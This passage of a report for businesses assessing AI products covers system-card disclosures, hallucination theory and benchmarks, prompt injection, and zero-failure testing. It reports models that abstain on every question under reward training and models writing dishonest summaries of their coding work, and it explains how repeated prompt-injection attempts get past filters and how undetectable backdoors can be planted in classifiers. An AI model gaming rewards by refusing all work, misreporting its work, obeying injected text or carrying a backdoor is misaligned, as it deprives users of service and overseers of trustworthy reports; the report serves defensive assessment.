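All of these studies concern models, whereas a deployer usually buys a finished product. Staufer and colleagues studied products, recording information about 30 agents under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other services, evaluation, and safety. They chose widely used products and examined them in depth, so their results may not apply to a ten-person software firm's product. A deployer could still use the six headings to organise its questions to such a firm.

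### The limits of checking documents

An audit of documents can establish that a company disclosed something, but not that the disclosure is true. The Transparency Index assessed whether IBM had described its training data in enough detail, without inspecting the data itself. It also generally awarded the point when a company explained that a contract prevented disclosure, so a company can get credit for an item that its customers still cannot see.

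An audit also cannot establish that the information is sufficient, because that depends on who needs it and why. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Among the builders, 53% said that current practice met their needs very well, compared with 28% of users. One likely reason is that specialists write the documents for other specialists. Only 29% of users had heard of system cards or used them, compared with 73% of builders.

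When the researchers asked the builders to imagine choosing between models, 38% put limits on a model's use among the three most useful kinds of information, up from 15% in an everyday scenario. The share who chose at least one item such as independent audits, benchmark results or facts about training data rose from 56% to 77%. The German study suggests that providers' public documents will often lack the information builders want when choosing a model.

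The 53% figure is weak evidence that builders get enough information to assess risk, because the survey recorded what people believed was available. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether anyone had independently audited the AI tool they used. Builders who have never needed a hallucination rate may also be satisfied with documents that lack one.

### What system cards say about hallucination and prompt injection

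The largest providers test for both failures, and their system cards are the obvious place to look for results. The table gives some of the main claims Anthropic and OpenAI made about models they released in 2026. Two of the figures come from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a digital agency's guide to a 319-page system card.

| Model | What the provider measured | Result | Attempts and safeguards |
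|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Prompt injection, on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | The best result on that benchmark so far | The summary gives no number of attempts; the result is for Mythos 5, without the extra filters on Fable 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Digital Applied) | Prompt injection by adaptive attacks, in coding | 0.41% success, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 attempts per scenario |
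| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Digital Applied) | Dishonest summaries, in coding | 4.6%, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not an attack test |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Hallucination | "Markedly improved" on Sonnet 4.6 | Not an attack test |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Prompt injection | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol | No number of attempts with the claim |

These results do not show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are safer. OpenAI's claim, repeated in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with an earlier OpenAI model. A provider could make the same claim after reducing the rate of successful attacks from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, but attacks would still succeed 20 times as often against the first model as against the second. Anthropic's result on the Gray Swan benchmark compares its model with other models, but only under the conditions of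 that benchmark.

Even an exact percentage can be ambiguous, so an assessor has to ask what the provider counted. If 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56). If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the same attacker has a 0.41% chance. The 56% figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, and in some scenarios every attempt may fail.

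Hallucination rates have a similar problem, because they depend on whether the total includes questions the model declined to answer. If a model declines 40 questions out of 100 and gets 6 of the other 60 wrong, its provider can truthfully report an error rate of 6% of questions or 10% of answers. A model that never declines might have a higher rate than this one on the first measure and a lower rate on the second.

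Providers may also test a model with different safeguards from those an integrator gets. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic applied its findings on malicious attacks against Mythos 5 "by extension" to Fable 5, the version for general use. The two can behave differently because Fable 5 has filters for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and chemistry, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An integrator can have the system refuse these requests or pass them to the less capable Opus 4.8. If it passes them on, some answers will come from a model against which attackers succeeded five times as often, by Digital Applied's figures. A furniture shop's assistant would seldom trigger the filters, but an assistant for a company's security team might do so every day. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, also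 describes the next versions as one model with filters added to Fable.

An operator's instructions also affect how safely a model behaves. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat website, the site's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. In the June card, Anthropic also reported that it had largely dealt with some child-safety problems by changing the site's instructions and was still working on a fix in the model's training. An integrator that reaches the model through an API writes its own instructions, so it should not assume that fixes made in the site's instructions protect its system.

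The biggest obstacle to using these figures is that the tests differ from the job the model will do. A coding agent reads program files and runs commands, while the furniture retailer's assistant reads emails and quotes the returns policy, so attacks that work on one may fail on the other. A low rate of dishonest summaries in coding is reassuring to a software company, but it is weak evidence of whether the retailer's assistant will invent a 60-day return period. The figures are most useful for ruling out a model that does badly even in its provider's own tests, and for deciding what to ask the provider next.

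### Why providers withhold information

Providers have several reasons to disclose less than assessors would like. Smith and colleagues mention competition, intellectual property, legal and reputational risk, security and privacy. The Transparency Index adds that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. Publishing good scores on tests of ability helps to sell a model, whereas publishing bad results on tests of risk could help someone sue its maker.

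Some companies disclose these things anyway. IBM earned all 34 points for describing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so a company's own choices clearly matter. But IBM's example does not prove that disclosure would do as little harm to every company. IBM put the total cost of its model at about 10 million dollars. The companies thought to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about it, and they may have more to lose. A publicly funded developer has less reason to keep secrets, which may be why Apertus 70B, from the Swiss AI initiative, scored highest in the study by Dalerci and colleagues.

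The three highest scorers in the Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Their customers take on the model's risks and have good reason to ask about them. These scores are evidence against what one company told the Index team, that this kind of openness was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

Security and trade secrecy are better reasons for withholding the details of working attacks than for withholding summary figures. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index described in general terms how they protect their models from theft. These included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

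The work involved is an obstacle to disclosure, though a modest one when a provider only has to report what it already knows. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy, while the seven that took part had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request. Testing takes more work than reporting. A provider that has already measured how often its model invents facts when summarising documents has to do little more than check the figure before sharing it, but one that has never measured this would have to choose a test, run it and perhaps repeat it for every new version.

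## What theory says about hallucination, prompt injection and testing

An assessor can work out a good deal about how a model will fail even without the provider's test results. A model that only imitates its training text will state some falsehoods. One that is allowed to answer "I don't know" can avoid them by answering fewer questions. Prompt injection has no complete fix in current models because they have no reliable internal way to separate the operator's instructions from untrusted text. A run of tests without a failure puts an upper bound on how often ordinary users will see one, but it is weak evidence about attacks, because attackers choose their inputs.

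### Why imitating text produces falsehoods

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, which produces a "base model". In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant and try, among other things, to make it hallucinate less. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining produces falsehoods and why post-training does not remove them all. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

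Their proof links writing answers to an easier task, judging whether an answer is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every possible text a probability. The test counts a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. A model that does badly on this test must also write falsehoods:

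error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

- The error rate is the share of the model's own outputs that contain a falsehood.
- The misjudgement rate is the share of test statements that the model puts on the wrong side of the cutoff.
- V is the number of valid responses to a question and E the number of plausible wrong ones. (If questions differ, V is the largest number for any question and E the smallest.) For a birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.5%.
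- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts above the cutoff and how often such texts occur in the language it is imitating.

If a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is 1%, at least 18.5% (20 − 0.5 − 1) of its answers about birthdays are false.

The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes statements. Errors make up half the test, so each error has a weight of 1/(2E). If the model puts an error above the cutoff, it produces that error with a probability of more than 1/E, over twice its weight in the test. The model can also misclassify true statements by putting them below the cutoff. If it is well calibrated, it produces texts from below the cutoff as often as they occur in real language. But there are only V true statements, and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they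 have a probability of at most V/E, and the rest of the output from below the cutoff must be false.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model produced the texts above the cutoff too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training pushes the model toward such improvements.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from other examples the way it can learn spelling. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

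The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. This does not mean that the model forgets whatever it reads only once. A base model asked for a birthday that is missing from its training data still tends to give a date, because the text it imitates usually gives one, and a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

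The full bound subtracts several terms from the singleton rate. One of them, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, is large unless N is very large. For a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so missing facts alone do not force it to do much worse.

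Models also make errors for other reasons. They process text in chunks rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard, and they can repeat errors from their training data. The singleton rate does not explain invented references well. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, but models have often made them up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

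An integrator cannot use this theory to calculate its own system's hallucination rate. It does not know the singleton rate, because providers rarely disclose enough about their training data. Post-training also changes the model's calibration, and the singleton rate has little bearing on answers taken from retrieved documents. The theory is more useful for choosing what to test. Tests should include more questions about obscure facts that the system must recall without a document than about famous ones.

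### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but most tests give no credit for that response. Suppose a model is sure to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The table compares guessing with abstaining when a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer incurs the penalty shown.

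| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With no penalty, guessing wins even though it produces 30 falsehoods. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and an error costs L points, guessing earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

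The same formula gives a threshold for a real system. If a correct answer about insurance saves 10 euros of staff time and a false one costs 5,000 euros, L is 500 and the system should answer only when it is more than 99.8% likely to be right. If a correct product description also saves 10 euros but a false one costs 20 euros to correct, L is 2 and the threshold is 67%. Both thresholds assume that abstaining costs nothing, and they fall if a member of staff has to take over.

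Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded abstaining.

The 2026 paper tests how this affects a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On 4,326 short factual questions, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so the model would have looked worse on a leaderboard. With a penalty of 1 point per error, however, the safeguard raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The pattern was the same for three other leading models. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing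 is harmless and otherwise abstain.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard, but it does not measure how much leaderboards have influenced the way companies train models. A training experiment in *KARL* (2026) supports the argument more directly. When the researchers rewarded a model only for right answers, it became more accurate but stopped abstaining altogether.

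### Training a model to abstain

Penalising errors is easier in a test than in training. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) accept that a rational test-taker would respond to a penalty by answering only when confident enough, but they prove that a model trained step by step can instead drift towards refusing everything. This can happen when answering every question would lose points on average and the model uses some of the same machinery to decide about different questions, so that learning to refuse hard questions makes it refuse easy ones too.

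Developers usually include a term in training that pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour, but here that pull weakens as the model stops answering. The training score also rises towards zero, so the collapse can look like progress. The full proof does not cover an ordinary language model, but in an experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions it could still solve.

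Other experiments show how sensitive models are to the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" made one small model abstain on 41% of multiple-choice medical questions and cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same reward made another small model abstain on every question. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a model that received 1 point for a working program and 0.1 for abstaining. It abstained on all 400 tasks in a coding benchmark, so its hallucination rate was zero, but it solved none of the tasks.

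Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only when the system is in use. This would suit integrators, because the insurer could set its threshold at 99.8% and the furniture shop a lower one. The approach depends on the model's confidence being accurate for the integrator's own questions, which the integrator would have to test.

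### Why hallucination is not inevitable

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The word "calibrated" matters because some badly calibrated models can avoid errors. For example, a model might answer every question with "I don't know", when only 5% of the answers in its training text do so. It misjudges the other 95% of valid answers, which make up 47.5% of the test. Doubling this gives 95%, but δ is also 95%, because the model says "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 5%. The bound falls below zero, so it does not require the model to make any errors.

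Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their example is a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise abstains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, makes the same point. The example is correct, but it does not show that anyone can build a system both this reliable and as versatile as a modern assistant.

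A separate argument for inevitability comes from the theory of computation. Some sets of yes-or-no questions in mathematics are undecidable, which means no program can answer every question in the set correctly. A program that must always answer will therefore sometimes be wrong. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers programs that may abstain. Such a program can avoid every error, but there are sets of questions it cannot cover completely. For example, no program that always stops can say "yes" to every statement provable in a sufficiently rich formal theory and "no" to every statement the theory refutes.

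This limit concerns the hardest cases in mathematics, and Imamura does not use it to estimate how often real models hallucinate. A customer's question about the return period for a sofa is decidable. For most businesses, the practical limit is how many questions they can reasonably leave unanswered or pass to a person.

Even with retrieval, right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for guessing when the search finds nothing useful. An assessor should therefore include questions that the documents do not answer and count how often the system reports that the answer is missing.

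### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around the email to label it as data, but the markers are tokens too. Training can make a model likely to treat the marked text as data, but no separate mechanism forces it to.

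Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into one of these commands, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. In both attacks, text meant as data acts as an instruction.

David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, largely thanks to better defaults and methods such as parameterised queries. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text as a value, whatever it contains, but a language model has no equivalent way to keep text separate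 from commands.

Adding one would be difficult, because an assistant often has to act on requests in the text it reads. If a customer emails to cancel an order, the request is part of the data, and the assistant should respond to it. If the same customer asks for another shopper's address, the assistant should refuse. The customer has a right to make the first request but not the second, and the model has to infer this from the text and any other information it has about the sender.

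David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a mathematical result like the hallucination bound. Somebody may eventually design a model that keeps instructions and data apart, but an assessor has to assess the models on sale now.

Filters and training can make attacks less likely to succeed. A filter that blocks known phrases is easy to evade, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. A second language model used as a filter can recognise more of them, but it also reads the attacker's text and may itself be manipulated. Developers also train models to prioritise the operator's instructions over anything in a document. This training doesn't guarantee that the model will do so, and it may fail on wording unlike anything the model was trained on. David C advises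 buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that a stranger can trick into misusing the powers its employer gave it. On this view, the safest protections are ordinary software limits on what the model can do. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a customer's email could look up that customer's order but not anyone else's, however persuasive the email.

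### What a test without failures proves

Suppose an assessor puts 300 typical questions to the furniture assistant and finds no false answers. The true rate might be zero, or the assessor might have been lucky. If the assistant answers each question falsely with probability p, and the questions are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the assessor sets this chance at 5%:

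(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound, by the rule | Exact bound | False answers a year at the rule's bound, out of 10,000 |
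|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 10 |

The bound means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of assessors running 300 tests would get a clean result. It does not mean the rate is probably close to 1%. For the insurance system, where each false answer costs 5,000 euros, 300 clean tests are still consistent with losses of 500,000 euros a year.

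Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound as if it were the expected rate can lead to bad decisions. They recommend using Bayesian methods to combine the test results with whatever else the assessor knows. Even if the assessor starts from no particular knowledge, the estimate depends on how that starting point is represented. Two common ways of representing it give expected rates of about 0.33% and 0.17% after 300 clean tests. An assessor can avoid much of the problem by recording a best estimate and an upper bound separately.

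O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule needs independent tests with a constant probability of failure. Ten wordings of each of 30 questions are less informative than 300 different questions. If the wordings made no difference, the bound would be 10% rather than 1%. The questions also have to resemble those customers will ask, and the model must not change after the test.

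The assessor must also be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before concluding anything from the fact that it found none. If the person checking the assistant's answers misses half of the false ones, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### Repeated attempts and chosen inputs

The formula behind the rule of three also gives an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

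1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent and each would succeed without the filter. Sending 69 emails takes almost no effort. Limiting the number of attempts, or noticing the failed ones, can therefore reduce the risk considerably even if the filter stays the same.

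Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure, so the formula is only a rough guide. A clean test gives much less assurance against an attacker than against ordinary errors, because the rule of three applies to inputs drawn at random, and an attacker searches for one that works. Suppose one email in a billion would make the assistant send out customer records. An assessor could try 3,000 random emails, find nothing and correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary emails are dangerous. But an attacker who finds the right email can use it every time. More random tests would hardly help, because the assessor would need about 3 billion clean ones to lower the upper bound to one in a billion.

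Tests by skilled attackers are better evidence, especially if the attackers adapt to the system's defences. Even then, a clean result shows only that those people failed with the time and methods they had. The 3/n limit does not apply to other attackers' success rate.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest developer could make dangerous inputs almost impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering an application. The model would behave normally on the bank's test data, but the company could sell applicants a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

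Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors can exist in two settings.

| What the examiner can do | Models covered | What the examiner cannot do | Mathematical assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send inputs to the model and see its outputs | Any classifier | Find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original | Digital signatures are secure |
| Inspect the whole model and its training data | Two simple kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer of a particular type | Tell whether the model has a backdoor | Certain problems, such as some involving lattices, are hard to solve |

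Both results assume a malicious trainer and an examiner with realistic limits on computing power. They concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the result for examiners who can inspect everything does not cover today's large language models. They prove that undetectable backdoors are possible, but are not evidence that any model provider has planted one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only plant mislabelled training examples cannot give a backdoor this kind of protection against a defender who has the model and enough labelled examples of the trigger.

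An integrator could not rule out a backdoor in a hosted model by testing. But a dishonest provider would hardly need one, since it runs the model and could alter the answers directly. Backdoors are a more distinct risk when a company downloads a model from a developer it does not know, or pays an outsider to fine-tune one. Having the parameters lets the company look for crude backdoors, though a clean inspection does not prove that there are none.

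Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive further training by the customer. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how large the secret input changes that trigger it are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. The developer could also prove that it carried out the training correctly, including its random choices. This is expensive and works best when the customer has specified the training method and is paying only for computing power. An integrator that buys a finished general-purpose model also relies on the provider's expertise, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future research.

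## Experiments that measure hallucination

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from 4% to about 60%, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests set different tasks and count errors differently. Some tests require a model to answer from memory, others check whether its answers are faithful to a document, and a few examine finished products. The document-based tests are the most relevant to the furniture retailer's assistant, which answers from the returns policy. They cannot replace a test on the retailer's own questions, but they help an integrator decide which safeguards are worth paying for.

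### Recall from memory

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks short factual questions with one correct answer. It has become too easy for models that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, and that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong. An assessor would therefore learn very little from a higher score.

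AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is harder. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how an AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields including law, health and software. Models get no documents or tools, and their instructions tell them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades the answers, which produces three figures:

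- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so abstaining neither gains nor loses points.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

The last definition can be misleading. Under this definition, a model that answers 90 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are false.

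Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The best net score in November 2025 was 4.8. The real improvement is probably larger, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. The difference between accuracy and net score is the share of questions answered incorrectly, which is still about 12% for Fable 5.2. That is over half of the 21% it does not get right, so it often guesses when it should abstain.

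Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but the rate for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is only 8%. An integrator that compared only hallucination rates might therefore choose a model with little factual knowledge.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points, which is good evidence that memorising the published questions has not inflated the results.

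### Faithfulness to a document

The FACTS suite, mostly by researchers at Google, has separate tests for answering from a document, from memory, with web search and about an image. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the document test. A model receives up to 32,000 tokens of text from areas such as retail, finance and medicine, and must summarise it or answer a question using only that text. Other models then judge whether the response is consistent with the text. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%, so the judges rejected about a quarter of its responses. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

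*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026), a smaller test, asked models about a figure that did not appear in a long document, to see whether they would make one up. On 204 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score may not be comparable with the others. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 204 questions is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

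### The Stanford test of legal research tools

The best-known test of finished products is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). It tested three legal research tools whose makers had advertised them as avoiding or even eliminating hallucinations: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three search a legal database before answering. For comparison, the study put the same questions to GPT-4 without a database.

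The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly in advance, so they could not drop or add questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly supported. Another grader, who had seen only the written rules, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

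| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The tools with retrieval did better but still gave many false or unsupported answers. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from retrieval. Magesh and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably encouraged it to guess, and the commercial tools may have differed from it in other ways. With 202 questions, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 percentage points.

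I don't treat Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI as equally reliable. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on as few questions as Lexis+ AI only because it did not fully answer most of them (last column).

The errors were often hard to spot. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI described a real case that another judge had decided. Software that only checked whether the cited case existed would have missed this error. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which a state court has no power to do on a question of federal law.

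These figures are now old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. *Commit or Abstain?*, a paper on legal AI from October 2026, still cites the 17% to 33% range as evidence about commercial tools. A law firm buying one of the newer products should ask for a new test rather than assume the old rates apply. It may need the vendor's permission to run one. Thomson Reuters refused the Stanford team access to AI-Assisted Research three times and agreed only after the first results came out.

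### Newer tests in law and medicine

More recent experiments suggest that good systems make fewer errors than the 2024 tools, though the experiments test different things. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four models. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20.1% of its answers about data protection and 8.3% of those about the civil code. The worst, which used a small Llama model, did so in nearly half of its answers about data protection.

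Searching one statute is much easier than searching all US case law, so these results do not prove that commercial tools have improved. Das and colleagues also give "strict" rates, which count only claims that the evidence contradicts. These should never exceed the ordinary rates, but the best system on the civil code has a strict rate of 16.6%, twice its ordinary rate. The strict figures are unsafe to use without an explanation for this discrepancy.

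Newer models are not always better at citing cases from memory. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight successive ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and checked over 8,000 citations. The share of fabricated citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with an early version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The count includes only cases that did not exist or whose name and reference did not match, so it excludes real cases that the model misdescribed.

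The HalluHard benchmark covers law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. It has 950 opening questions, and a second model, acting as the user, asks two follow-up questions after each. Outside programming, the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that cite a wrong source or go beyond what the source supports. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate, about 30%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search. The questions deliberately target obscure knowledge, so ordinary questions should produce fewer errors.

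Another medical benchmark, OpenAI's HealthBench, grades models on 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by physicians. Neither benchmark tests the finished products that hospitals and public authorities usually buy.

### Why rankings differ

Answering from memory and keeping to a document are different skills. The FACTS results from December 2025 show how far apart they can be.

| Model | From a document | From memory | With web search |
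|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Claude 4.5 Opus beat o3 by 26 points when answering from a document and lost by about as much when answering from memory. The retailer would have done better with Claude, though a quiz company might have preferred o3. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' claims against an artificial world whose facts the researchers know. On its hardest part, o3 had a lower hallucination rate (15.5%) than the newer GPT-5.5 (17.1%). GPT-5.5's figure is an average across 12 settings, and its rate was zero in some of them and 37.5% in another.

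The way testers score refusals can change a model's ranking even when the questions stay the same. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5's filters blocked questions in a graduate-level science test. The score was 93.18%, in second place, when the testers passed those questions to Opus 4.8, but fell to 55.56% and 94th place when they counted the refusals as failures. An integrator should use the figure that matches how its own system will handle refusals.

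### How errors add up

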